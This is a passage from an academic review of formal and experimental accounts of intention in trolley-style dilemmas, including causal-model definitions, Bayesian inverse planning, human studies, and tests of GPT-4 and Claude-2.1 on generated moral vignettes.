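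Quinn's distinction fits the results of the node test well. In the loop case, Hank intends the trolley to hit the man, and the collision kills him, so Hank's agency is direct. His agency is indirect in the switch case because he doesn't intend anything to happen to the man. The cave explorers and Terror Bomber are also direct agents, even if the explorers say they intend only to blow the man to pieces and the bomber says he intends only for the civilians to appear dead.

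Fischer and colleagues object with a story about Jack, who wants to ask Mary out in the library without Sam listening. He lures Sam away with a lie about music at a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something to further his purpose, and harm came of it, so he counts as a direct agent of Sam's death. But he is hardly the sort of person the doctrine has in mind. (The lie matters because Quinn's account covers only acts that infringe the victim's rights. Without that limit, it would also condemn a commander who sends his soldiers into battle in a justified war.)

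Quinn could reply that the harm has to come from exactly the aspect of the events that served the agent's purpose. Jack needed Sam to be out of the library, but the drive killed Sam, not his absence. But Terror Bomber could say that he needed the civilians only to seem dead, and that their actual deaths harmed them. The narrower rule would excuse him along with Jack, so the closeness problem returns.

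The story about Jack is a weak objection in trolley cases, because Jack had no idea that Sam would die, whereas Hank knows that the man on the loop will. Fischer and colleagues accept that the traditional doctrine concerns foreseen harm, and they separately consider a version of Quinn's distinction restricted to such harm. Under this version, the loop and switch cases differ even if Hank does not intend a death. But the fault then lies in using the man, whereas the doctrine was supposed to be about intending him harm.

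### Intention in causal models

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, replaced influence diagrams with causal models, which are sets of variables linked by equations. In the switch case, let A be 1 if Hank pulls the lever and 0 if he does not. One equation makes the five die if A is 0, and another makes the one die if A is 1. The paper represents Hank's state of mind by a utility function over complete outcomes, together with probabilities for anything he is unsure of.

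In this definition, an agent who does *a* intends to affect some variables if they belong to a set with two properties:

- If the variables in the set were going to take the values that *a* would give them anyway, some alternative to *a* would be at least as good.
- No smaller part of the set would be enough to make this true.

The definition resembles the earlier one but removes two of its ambiguities. The variables only have to *belong* to such a set, so Hank intends to save each of the five people even when they have separate variables. Because a tie is enough, the result for the loop case no longer depends on a small penalty for throwing switches. The definition also covers cases with two sufficient motives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that if the man on the side track were planning to blow up ten other people, an agent who pulled the lever would intend both to kill him and to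 save the five.

For the loop case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare two models. The first has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man, the man dying and the trolley stopping, and the collision causes both the death and the stop. The agent intends the collision but not the death, as in the 2015 account. The second model has no variable for the collision, and the death stops the trolley, so the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him, and they accept that intention depends on the choice of variables.

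One possible answer to Foot's question about closeness, then, is that two events are close enough when the agent does not represent them separately. But this would let an agent who represents them separately escape a charge that would apply to one who does not. It also makes the theory harder to test, since a researcher who gets an unwelcome result can merge or split variables until the result changes.

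Merging variables can hide good intentions as well as bad ones. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, worth 10 to her, and a job that the grades will bring, also worth 10. Studying lowers her utility by 1. If she were going to get good grades anyway, she would also get the job, so she would not study. If she were going to get only the job anyway, she would still study for the grades. The minimal set therefore contains the grades but not the job, so by the definition she does not intend to get the job, which seems wrong. They propose adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. The accomplishment and the job then form a separate minimal set.

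The same thing can happen in the loop case. Suppose Hank wants both to kill the man and to save the five, and the model has variables for the man's death and the stopping of the trolley but none for the collision. If the man were going to die anyway, the trolley would stop and Hank would have no reason to act. The death is therefore a minimal set by itself, and no minimal set contains the rescue. Hank counts as intending only to kill, although he would have thrown the switch just to save the five. If the model has a separate variable for the collision, the death and the rescue together form a minimal set, and Hank counts as intending both.

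Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also let the modeller choose a reference set of alternative actions to compare with the agent's own, whereas the earlier account compared that action with all the alternatives. Their example is Daniel, a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally. One programme supports five schools and four clinics, another supports two schools and five clinics, and each costs him 1 in overhead. He picks the first, which is worth 8 to him, while the second is worth 6.

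Daniel would switch to the second programme for its extra clinic if the five schools were going to get support anyway, but he would stay with the first if the four clinics were. So he intends to help only the schools when his choice is compared with every alternative, but both the schools and the clinics when it is compared only with doing nothing. The second answer is the natural one. The choice of comparison matters in any dilemma with a third option, but not in the switch and loop cases, where Hank's only alternative is to do nothing.

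The definition has a second stage for uncertain outcomes. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die, even if that happens. So Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require the intended outcome to be the best one the agent thinks possible. They admit that "hopes" is often the better word, since someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win five million dollars but hardly intends to. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) criticises the requirement because an agent may aim for an outcome that is merely good enough.

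Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, objected that the 2018 definition also lets an agent intend outcomes that he does not believe he can influence. In their own definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. They apply the guarantee only in the circumstances where it matters. Suppose a spy signals to enemy submarines to lure them into a minefield, but one misses the signal and wanders into the mines by chance. The spy did not intentionally cause that, because it would have happened whatever he did.

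The refinement does not change the trolley results. If the trolley were guaranteed to hit the man on the loop even if Hank did nothing, doing nothing would be as good as acting, but this would not be true if only the man's death were guaranteed. So the 2015, 2018 and 2024 definitions all distinguish the collision from the death when the model has a variable for each.

### Means and intention in logic

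Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's software treats intention as a basic concept, with its own symbol and rules of inference, rather than calculating an agent's intentions from his choice. It has a separate definition of a means.

In their definition, an effect is a means to a later effect if the later effect would no longer follow once every formula mentioning the people or things involved in the earlier one was removed from the description of the situation. This is close to Thomson's test, and it also makes the death a side effect in the switch case and a means in the footbridge case.

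Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated both cases with two people on the main track instead of five. Each death counted as −1, so one death in place of two was a net gain of 1, which exceeded their threshold of 0.5. The theorem prover confirmed that neither act was forbidden in itself, and that in both cases the agent intended a good effect and no bad one. The cases differed only in that pushing the man violated the condition that the harm must not be a means.

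They did not simulate the loop case, but their definition agrees with Thomson's test there too. The man's death is a means, so the doctrine of double effect forbids the act. The closeness problem does not arise, because deleting the man removes the collision and the death together. Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which drops the condition about means, permits the act.

Deleting a whole person can remove more than the effect being tested. Suppose Hank breaks his wrist as he throws the switch. The injury is a side effect. But if one deletes every formula that mentions Hank, nobody throws the switch and the people on the main track die, so by this definition the broken wrist is a means of saving them. The node test avoids this mistake because it removes only the injury. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and say it becomes unintuitive when two effects involve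 the same object.

The method also treats intention in less depth than the causal accounts do. The prover starts from the premise that the agent knows he has a duty to save the people on the main track, and derives that he intends to save them. It finds no intention to harm because nobody has written one into the description. Describing an agent who threw the switch out of hatred would require different formulas, and the method provides no way for an observer to arrive at them. The software also cannot handle uncertainty.

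Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defend keeping intentions separate from utilities. They argue that most people would highly value winning a million dollars but do not intend to win it, because it is out of their reach. This is a good objection to inferring intentions from utilities alone, but a weaker one to the node test, which also uses the agent's available choices and the probabilities of their effects.

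Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's other example concerns two self-driving cars, each of which has to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. On their account, only the other car complies with the doctrine. Since the two cars do the same thing in this situation, a verifier needs access to their intentions as well as their behaviour. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody could verify a system that was a complete black box. They add that one could ask such a system to state its intentions, but would then have to rely on it to report them honestly.

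## Inferring intention from a choice and predicting permissibility

To apply the node test, an observer who sees Hank throw the switch must first work out what Hank values. In the method of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, the observer considers the range of people who might be at the switch, works out what each would do, and rules out those who would have left it alone. This is called inverse planning because a planner reasons from desires to the best act, while the observer reasons back from the act to the desires that would have made it best.

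Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues base the update on Bayes' rule:

P(I, D, N | A) = P(D, N) × P(I | D, N) × P(A | I) / P(A)

Here A is the observed act, D the agent's desires, N the norm he follows and I his intention. P(D, N) is the prior, the probability the observer gave each combination of desires and norm before Hank acted. P(I | D, N) comes from solving the influence diagram, because an agent's desires and norm determine his best policy and the intention behind it. P(A | I) is 1 if the observed act belongs to the intended plan and 0 if it doesn't. P(A) is the overall probability of the act, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1. The left-hand side is the posterior, what the observer should believe after seeing the act.

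P(A) is hard to calculate directly, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use rejection sampling. A program draws an agent at random from the prior and works out what he would do. It keeps him if he would throw the switch and discards him otherwise. After many draws, the share of kept agents who intended harm approximates the probability that Hank did.

### The update by hand

The prior makes most agents benevolent. There is a 0.1 chance that the agent wants as many people dead as possible. Otherwise, there is a separate 0.05 chance for each track that he wants the people on it dead. Each survivor is worth 1 to an agent who wishes that person well and −1 to one who wants that person dead.

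Of 100,000 agents drawn from this prior, 10,000 want everybody dead. Among the other 90,000, 81,225 wish both tracks well, 4,275 want only the people on the side track dead, 4,275 want only those on the main track dead, and 225 happen to want both groups dead. The full model also multiplies the value of each track by a random number, to allow for errors of perception and judgment. The table omits the small penalty for throwing the switch and also this noise, except that agents with no preference split evenly. Its figures are hand calculations from the published parameters, not values that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report.

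| Agent's attitude | Number of agents | Five on main track, one on side | One on each | One on main track, five on side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes both tracks well | 81,225 | All throw | Half throw | None throw |
| Wants only the side track dead | 4,275 | All throw | All throw | All throw |
| Wants only the main track dead | 4,275 | None throw | None throw | None throw |
| Wants both tracks dead | 10,225 | None throw | Half throw | All throw |
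| **Total who throw** | | 85,500 | 50,000 | 14,500 |
| **Throw and intend harm** | | 4,275 | 9,388 | 14,500 |
| **Probability of intended harm** | | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1 |

Before Hank acts, the chance that he wants the person or people on the side track dead is 14.5% in every column. If he throws the switch, saving five people and killing one, it falls to 5%, because anyone who wanted everybody dead would have let the trolley hit the five. If throwing the switch kills five and saves one, it rises to 100%, because nobody who wanted the people on both tracks to live would have thrown it.

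A family tie can change the inference. The observer initially gives a 0.55 probability that the agent follows a norm of valuing loved ones more, which would make his brother count as much as 30 strangers. Suppose Hank turns the trolley away from his brother and onto five strangers. An agent who wishes everybody well would do this if he followed the norm, so the act no longer proves malice. The probability that Hank intended harm is 0.17 instead of 1, and the probability that he follows the norm rises to 0.88.

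If Hank turns the trolley away from five strangers and onto his brother, the effect is the opposite. The chance that he puts loved ones first falls to 0.17. The chance that he intended harm is 0.21, about four times what it would be with a stranger on the side track, because many of the well-meaning agents would have spared the brother.

### From intention to a verdict

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues turn these probabilities into predicted permissibility with two S-shaped curves. The first depends on intention and the second on the number of lives saved minus the number lost:

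- Intention score = 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (1 − P(intended harm) − 0.7)))

 which simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (0.3 − P(intended harm))))
- Lives score = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (lives saved − lives lost)))

The predicted permissibility is 0.8 times the intention score plus 0.2 times the lives score. The intention score passes one half when the probability of intended harm is 0.3, so a moderate suspicion is enough to pull the verdict down sharply. These are again hand calculations, with the brother counted as one life in the lives score:

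| Main track | Side track | Intended harm | Intention score | Lives score | Permissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | One | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| One | One | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| One | Five | 1 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Brother | Five | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Five | Brother | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Leaving out the noise makes the largest difference when Hank kills five to save one. With exponential noise, the kind in the published model, an agent who wishes everybody well would do this one time in six, perhaps because he misjudges the situation or happens to care more about the one. Adding this noise lowers the probability of intended harm from 1 to 0.49 and raises permissibility from 0.05 to 0.22. The other two cases without a brother hardly change, with permissibility becoming 0.81 for five against one and staying at 0.65 for one against one.

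### The experiment

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model by varying who stood on each track. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, and at least one track always held a single person, which gave 11 configurations. In the published data, Hank always throws the switch. The 100 participants answered whether he threw it in order *not* to kill those on the main track, as well as the questions about permissibility, killing and loved ones.

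Participants found the act more permissible the more people it saved and the fewer it killed. They were less willing to permit killing the brother than killing a stranger, and less willing to permit saving him as more strangers died for it. In every case, they were more likely to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill. They most often said he intended to kill when at least as many people died as lived, or when the victim was the brother.

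The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at R = 0.97. A version with only three of the five fitted parameters reached 0.95. It kept the chance of general malice (now 0.15), the chance of the loved-ones norm and the value of a brother.

Those correlations are high, but there were only 39 averages to predict, and the curves for permissibility contain four numbers in addition to the five parameters. A correlation also shows only that predictions and answers rise and fall together. Many models would reproduce much of that pattern simply by predicting that an act is less permissible when it kills more people.

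Kleiman-Weiner's thesis addresses some of this with three larger studies, of 202, 198 and 245 people. The first repeated the brother cases and added versions in which the agent leaves the switch alone. The second finally tested the story with two switches, giving the second switch a 0%, 40%, 90% or 100% chance of being broken. The more deaths participants could expect from the first throw, the less permissible they judged it. When the agent threw the first switch despite the danger, participants inferred that he liked taking risks to save everybody, which gave him a motive other than killing.

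In the third study, the agent owned the train company, and equipment worth over 20 million dollars stood on one of the tracks. If he saved the equipment and one man, and five people died as a result, participants tended to infer that he wanted to save the equipment and did not particularly want to save the one man or kill the five people.

A revised model with four fitted parameters correlated with the answers from all three studies at R = 0.95. Kleiman-Weiner compared this intention model with a statistical model that weighted features such as the number of people on each track and the presence of a brother. He repeatedly fitted both models to half the data and tested them on the other half. The intention model reached 0.94, and the feature model, which had 96 parameters, reached 0.71. This comparison gives stronger evidence than the 2015 correlation did that inferred mental states help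 to predict the answers, although a feature model with better-chosen features might have scored higher.

None of these experiments included the loop case. The 2015 experiment varied only numbers and kinship on switch tracks, where killing the person on the side track never helps save anyone. If Hank intended to kill in those cases, he must have wanted the death for its own sake. The 0.97 figure therefore supports a claim about suspected malice, while the doctrine of double effect also condemns people who use a harm as a means without malice.

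### What the formula implies for the loop case

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues checked the loop case only qualitatively. Their model counts the collision as intended only in that case, which people judge less permissible, so the predicted difference is in the right direction. They did not calculate how large it should be.

The fitted formula's prediction of permissibility changes by 68 percentage points depending on whether hitting the man counts as intending harm (the closeness problem). Every agent who throws the switch to save the five needs the collision, so if hitting counts, the probability of intended harm is 1, the intention score is almost zero, and permissibility is 0.16. If only killing counts, the probability of intended harm is 0.05, as in the switch case, and permissibility is 0.84.

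Neither 16% nor 84% fits the human data well. The five figures for the loop case in the studies by Hauser, Mikhail, Zimmerman, May and Awad and their colleagues range from 48% to 89%, all far above 16%. 84% is near the top of that range, but it is no lower than the answer for the switch case, whereas Awad and colleagues found a drop of nine points from switch to loop and Hauser and colleagues found a drop of 33.

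Uncertainty about Hank's desires can't produce a value in between, because no benevolent desire makes the collision unnecessary. But people may disagree about what counts as harm. If 41% of them counted the collision and the rest counted only the death, the average would be the 56% that Hauser and colleagues found. To match the 72% in the Moral Machine data, 17% would have to count the collision. Such disagreement could explain the results, but this doesn't test the model, since some mixture would fit any result between 16% and 84%.

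The thesis makes the problem worse because its revised formula multiplies three quantities: the probability that the agent did not intend harm, the probability that he intended to help, and a factor that shrinks as his act falls further short of the best one available. If the collision in the loop case counts as intended harm, the first quantity is zero, so throwing the switch has a permissibility of zero. If it does not count, the permissibility is about 0.95 without noise.

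### The presumption of good intentions

Levine, Mikhail and Leslie tested the observer's starting assumptions more directly in *Presumed Innocent?* (2018). They proposed that people have a "good intention prior", meaning that when an act has a good and a bad effect, people presume the agent intended only the good one unless they have evidence to the contrary.

In the first experiment, 169 adults read a switch case with five people on the main track and one on the side track. Some participants learned nothing about the agent's aim, some learned that he meant to save the five, and some learned that he meant to kill the one. Participants then said whether throwing the switch was permissible and chose between two explanations of the act, saving and killing. A second experiment, with 165 adults, put one person on the main track and five on the side track.

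| What participants learned | Five against one: he meant to save | Five against one: permissible | One against five: he meant to save | One against five: permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about his aim | 98% | 72% | 95% | 30% |
| He meant to save | 98% | 78% | 98% | 35% |
| He meant to kill | 33% | 49% | 18% | 18% |

People who learned nothing about the agent's aim answered much like people who learned that he meant well. In the first experiment, they could have inferred his good intention from the act, since an agent who wanted deaths would have left the switch alone. Levine and colleagues ran the second experiment to rule that out. In it, throwing the switch caused more deaths than leaving it alone, yet 95% still said that the agent wanted to save the one person.

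This result is hard to reconcile with the 2015 model. Without noise, the model gives malice a probability of 1 in the case of one against five, and a lower prior probability of malice would not change this, because nobody who wished the people on both tracks well would throw the switch. With noise, the probability of malice is still 0.49, yet only one in twenty participants chose killing as the explanation. These two figures are not strictly comparable, since participants had to choose one explanation, and someone who thought malice 40% likely would still have chosen saving. But the formula gives the 30% permissibility that Levine and colleagues observed only if the probability of malice is about 41%. It seems unlikely that people were that suspicious on average when so few chose killing.

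If the 5% chance of malice is taken at face value, the formula gives a permissibility of 0.73, more than twice the observed share. Levine and colleagues conclude that people condemned the act because its bad effects outweighed its good ones, even though they thought the agent meant well. That judgment applies the doctrine's condition of proportion. Their conclusion suggests that the 2015 formula attributes to intention some of the effect of the number of deaths.

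The formula also seems to underestimate how permissible people find an act when the agent intends harm. If Hank certainly meant to kill one person, and the act saved five, it predicts 16% permissibility, but 49% of participants permitted the act after learning that this was his aim. However, a third of the participants still said that he meant to save the five. Accounting for them raises the prediction to about 38%, which a sample of 55 people is too small to rule out.

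Levine and colleagues also told 133 children aged three to six a story about a girl who puts up a gate that stops a squirrel from eating five children's cookies. The squirrel eats another child's cookie instead. Among the children who learned nothing about the girl's aim, 66% said she did not make that child sad on purpose, as did 60% of those who learned she meant well and 14% of those who learned she meant harm. The presumption therefore seems to develop early, although these children agreed with each other far less than the adults did.

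The side-effect effect seems to conflict with this result, since people call a bad side effect intentional more readily than a good one. Levine and colleagues offer two reasons why the findings may be compatible. First, in the stories that produce the effect, the agent says openly that he does not care about the side effect, which gives people information about his attitude. Second, the effect is much weaker when people are asked whether it was the agent's *intention* to bring about the outcome, which is closer to what Levine and colleagues asked.

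### Whether intention bears on permissibility at all

The formula gives intention 80% of the weight. Thomson thinks it should have none in cases like these, because intention is evidence about the agent, not about whether he may act. T. M. Scanlon develops her objection in the first part of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. He quotes a 1999 article in which she says that people confuse whether a person may do something with whether doing it shows him to be a bad person. A doctor who dislikes her dying patient may relish giving him a painkiller that will also kill him. This is a serious moral fault, but it does not follow that the patient should have to wait for a kinder doctor.

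Scanlon also imagines a commander asking a prime minister whether a raid is permissible. The raid would destroy a munitions plant and kill civilians nearby, and their deaths would probably weaken public support for the war. Whether the raid is permissible depends on whether destroying the plant is important enough to justify the expected deaths. It would be odd for the prime minister to reply that it depends on whether the commander would intend the deaths or only foresee them.

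Scanlon does not think Thomson has fully explained why intention seems to matter. He takes up Bennett's point that it is unclear why someone who uses a harm as a means should be a worse person than someone who merely accepts it for the same goal. The doctor seems bad because her ultimate end is the patient's death. If we can learn little about character from the distinction between means and side effects, then confusing acts with character can't be the whole reason people draw it.

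Scanlon's own explanation is that people use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how somebody decided. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug that could save either one patient or five others. It may give the drug to the five. But if the five need organs instead, it may not withhold the drug from the one so that he dies and they can have his organs. Scanlon argues that this is wrong because the duty to treat a patient has an exception for other patients who need the same drug, but none for people who could use his organs. On his account, a doctor who withholds the drug for the organs also reasons badly, because he aims at the patient's death, and it is easy to mistake this flaw in the reasoning for what makes the act wrong.

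The loop case is also difficult for Scanlon, though he thinks turning the trolley there seems permissible. The rule behind his hospital example would be that the benefits of someone's death or injury can't justify causing it. If stated broadly, this rule would forbid turning the trolley in the loop case, since the five benefit from the collision. Scanlon accepts that the rule may need to be weaker and more complicated, and he does not claim to have shown that intention never affects permissibility.

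McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, replies to a similar example of Thomson's, in which a pilot asks whether he may bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. Thomson finds it absurd that the pilot should examine his own intention to find out. McMahan answers that defenders of the doctrine need not recommend this, since someone who wants to act permissibly will usually settle whether he may act before forming an intention. If the pilot has already decided to bomb the facility in order to kill the children, one can sensibly tell him that he may not drop the bombs for that purpose.

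Kamm also objects that the children have no claim on the pilot's reasons. If the bombing would be permissible with a good intention, his bad intention makes nothing worse for them. McMahan points out that Quinn thought otherwise, holding that people's rights protect them more strongly against intended harm than against merely foreseen harm.

McMahan also argues that Kamm's objection would count against the distinction between killing and letting die. He imagines a stranger whom an enemy is about to murder. You could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you may let him die. His organs would save several other people, but the murderer might damage them, so you shoot the stranger in the head. He is no worse off than if you had let the murderer kill him, yet shooting him seems wrong. Kamm and Thomson both accept that killing is often worse than letting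 die, though this distinction also concerns the agent's part in the death rather than how badly the victim fares.

The argument weakens the suggestion that a fact about the agent can affect permissibility only if it makes a difference to the victim. It does not show that intention affects permissibility, because a critic could say that killing matters for reasons unrelated to intention, or that some other feature makes the shooting wrong.

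Other replies concern what the doctrine is. According to Wołk, Scanlon's later book *Moral Dimensions* targets an absolutist version, in which permissibility depends solely on intention. Neither Mangan's four conditions nor the 2015 formula, which also counts lives, is absolutist in this sense. Cavanaugh (2016), in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, defends the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's use of the distinction to judge acts. He traces part of the dispute to whether people can create moral dilemmas for themselves. The malicious doctor may seem to be in such a dilemma if she owes her patient the drug but is not permitted to give it with the aim she has.

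Thomson and Scanlon could be right about ethics even if ordinary people judge differently. A model of human verdicts needs only the descriptive claim that people treat intention as relevant, and the first experiment by Levine and colleagues supports that claim. The act and its consequences stayed the same, but 72% of people who learned nothing about the agent's aim called the act permissible, compared with 49% of those who learned that he meant to kill. In the second experiment, the share fell from 30% to 18%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

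A bad motive that involves no wish to harm anyone may have less effect. In Kleiman-Weiner's study of the train company, the valuable equipment generally made the owner's choice seem less permissible, but the effects were subtle. Both experiments varied what the agent ultimately wanted, so neither isolates the case that most distinguishes the doctrine, in which two agents want the same good outcome but only one needs the harm to reach it.

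## Language models on vignettes that vary only the role of the harm

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories from a template, because pairs that differ only in the role of the harm are slow to write by hand. Their collection, OffTheRails, has 400 stories, with eight versions of each of 50 scenarios. They tested people and two language models from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4-0613 and Anthropic's Claude-2.1, on 80 of the stories.

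### Building the OffTheRails stories

The template is a causal graph that links an action, a harm and a good outcome. In a means story, the action causes the harm, and the harm causes the good outcome. In a side-effect story, the action causes each separately, so the good outcome doesn't depend on the harm.

Two more features vary. One is whether the agent could have avoided the harm by choosing otherwise (evitable) or something else would have caused it anyway (inevitable). The other is whether the agent acts (commission) or fails to prevent the harm (omission). With two options for each of the three features, there are eight versions.

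In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a city park. The means version begins "As a means to improve some of the park's facilities", and in it the renovation requires temporarily depriving the community of a beloved space. In the evitable version, residents keep their park if Noor does not renovate. In the inevitable version, they lose it anyway because the city has mandated construction. In the omission versions, a colleague plans the renovation and Noor does not stop her.

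GPT-4 first wrote the stories' means and side-effect backgrounds in separate requests, because it had not reliably kept the two distinct when it wrote both at once. This step needed human supervision. GPT-4 then added the sentences about evitability and action, and the researchers combined the pieces. An evitable story and its inevitable partner therefore share a background and differ in little more than a sentence, but a means story and its side-effect partner have separately written backgrounds, which may describe different harms and benefits.

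*Off The Rails*, a 2023 pilot study by Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues, used an earlier set of stories that GPT-4 had written without instructions about severity. The harms ranged from a major ordering the killing of a child to win approval for a military mission, in a means story, to children getting tired when a kindergarten teacher introduces a programme with longer hours, in a side-effect story. Five members of the laboratory rated the harms in ten scenarios from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.10 for means stories and 2.80 for side-effect stories. The benefits also differed, averaging 4.40 for means stories and 3.10 for side-effect stories.

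The 100 participants in the pilot gave clearly lower permissibility ratings to stories with worse harms, but the role of the harm had no credible effect on those ratings. (The published figures are hard to reconcile. The estimated effect of harm was −0.57. If that applies to each point of rated harm, the 1.3-point gap should have lowered the ratings of means stories by about 0.74, but they were only 0.09 lower.)

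For the 2024 study, the researchers told GPT-4 to pair mild harms with mild benefits and severe harms with large ones. They had 80 people rate the outcomes in ten scenarios on a seven-point scale from very bad to very good. People rated severe harms 1.42 points worse than mild ones, and large benefits 0.69 points better. The ratings did not differ credibly between stories where the harm was a means and stories where it was a side effect, so the imbalance found in the pilot was gone.

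The main test used only the mild versions, because severe harms can mask the effects of other factors. Its results therefore concern inconvenience and disappointment, and may not apply to deaths.

### What people and models answered

In the main test, 100 people each rated 16 stories, two from each of the eight versions, so each story received 20 ratings. For each story, they rated how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the agent's action was morally permissible and, separately, that the agent intended the negative outcome.

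| Contrast in people's ratings | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Evitable minus inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Commission minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

Brackets show 95% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true difference with 95% probability according to the statistical model.

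People rated harm as a means less permissible and more intended than harm as a side effect, as the researchers had predicted. But the drop in permissibility was tiny, about 0.14 points if converted to a seven-point scale. That is a little over half the smallest difference among the six intention pairs that Cushman and colleagues tested in 2006. Evitability had an effect more than twice as large.

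The results for actions and omissions make the effect of the harm's role harder to interpret. Fränken and colleagues predicted that people would rate harmful actions as less permissible than failures to prevent harm, but people rated them slightly more permissible. They report no credible effect here, although the interval excludes zero, as it does for the role of the harm. If the difference of 0.08 between actions and omissions is too small to matter, it is hard to conclude much from the difference of 0.09 for the role of the harm. If both are real, the study's stories produced the reverse of a well-established finding about actions and omissions, which suggests that something unintended in them can shift ratings by about as much as the role of the harm does.

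Fränken and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects. Failing to stop a colleague differs from failing to divert a runaway trolley because the colleague is also responsible for what happens. Readers may also suspect that someone else would renovate the park if Noor did not, even in the version where her choice is supposed to determine whether it is renovated.

For each of the same 80 stories, the researchers collected 20 answers from GPT-4 and five from Claude. They set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to 1.0. Both models rated the agent's conduct as less permissible, and the harm as more intended, when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect. They did the same when the harm was avoidable rather than unavoidable. Their permissibility ratings showed no clear difference between harm caused by acting and harm caused by failing to act.

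The paper tabulates contrasts only for people and charts the models' averages, so the direction of the models' shift is clearer than its size. The pilot does give figures for GPT-4-0613, which reasoned step by step before answering. It rated means stories 0.05 points less permissible than side-effect stories, with an interval from 0.29 points less to 0.18 points more. It rated the harm as 0.85 points more intended, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.37. The corresponding figures for people in the pilot were 0.09 and 0.33, so the role of the harm affected GPT-4's ratings of intention more than people's, but barely affected its ratings of permissibility.

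The pilot found no clear pattern in Claude's ratings of either permissibility or intention, but in the 2024 study Claude's ratings followed much the same pattern as GPT-4's. The two studies used different stories and sampling, so the difference may not reflect a change in the model.

The models' intention ratings call for particular caution. Both models often gave either the neutral midpoint, which Fränken and colleagues treat as a refusal to answer, or the lowest possible rating. An average of 2 could therefore come from a mixture of ones and threes. If a model gave the midpoint more often when the harm was a means, its average intention rating would rise even if it never attributed an intention to anybody. The two models' ratings also agreed less on intention (a correlation of 0.30) than on permissibility (0.63).

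### Causal structure or wording

The park story is supposed to describe harm as a means, but the residents' loss of the park does not help improve its facilities. Noor could renovate the park just as well if nobody used it, so the loss is a side effect by Thomson's test. The test of fixing an outcome in advance gives the same result. If the residents were going to lose the park for a while anyway, Noor would still have to do the work, as she does in the inevitable version.

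Even if closing the park counts as a means because the builders need it empty, the residents' disappointment only follows from the closure. The closeness problem therefore arises again here, with a milder harm.

One item from the pilot is harder to classify. Jake, an urban planner, orders a historical building demolished to make way for a hospital. If the building vanished overnight, he could still build the hospital, so by Thomson's test its loss is not a means. But if the building were going to come down anyway, he would not need to order the demolition, so by the fixing test he intends its loss. The two tests can disagree when the person or thing harmed is an obstacle.

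In the inevitable means stories, it is also unclear why the agent would need to act. In the story about Major Sarah, another strategist would order the child's killing whatever she did. If the killing wins approval for the mission no matter who orders it, Sarah has no reason to give the order, and an observer who infers intentions from choices would have to look for some other motive. Half of the means stories in OffTheRails are inevitable, so the contrast of −0.09 averages over many stories with this problem.

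Wording may explain some of the shift. The 2024 instructions had GPT-4 introduce the harm in means stories with the phrase "as a means to". In the pilot, the instructions for side-effect stories prescribed "However, as a side effect of". Language models are trained on a great deal of moral philosophy, in which using someone as a means is usually condemned. A model, or a person, could give a lower rating because of the phrase "as a means to" alone, without working out whether the harm contributes to the good.

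A tester could separate the two explanations by varying the phrase "as a means to" and the causal structure independently. In one story, Noor closes the park because angry residents will then vote for the money to improve it, so their anger is a means. In the other, the building work closes the park for a month, and the residents' anger is a side effect. The tester would tell each story with and without the phrase. Comparing the ratings would show whether the effect comes from the wording or from the causal role of the anger. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Noor manipulates the residents in only one of the stories.

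GPT-4's trouble writing the stories is another reason to doubt that its ratings shifted because it grasped causal structure, though a model that mixes up means and side effects when it writes might still distinguish them when it reads. GPT-4 also judged stories it had written itself, which can bias an evaluation, as Fränken and colleagues warn on a poster about the study. Claude had not written the stories and its ratings shifted in the same direction, so GPT-4's familiarity with its own text can't be the whole explanation. But Claude read the same phrases, so the wording might still explain the shift in both models.

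As a quality check in the pilot, two of the authors read all 50 sets of stories. One judged that 88% followed the assigned structure, and the other 92%. Because they already knew which structure each story was meant to follow, they may have been inclined to accept stories like the one about the park, where the wording refers to a means that is not in the plot.

### Published dilemmas in MoCa

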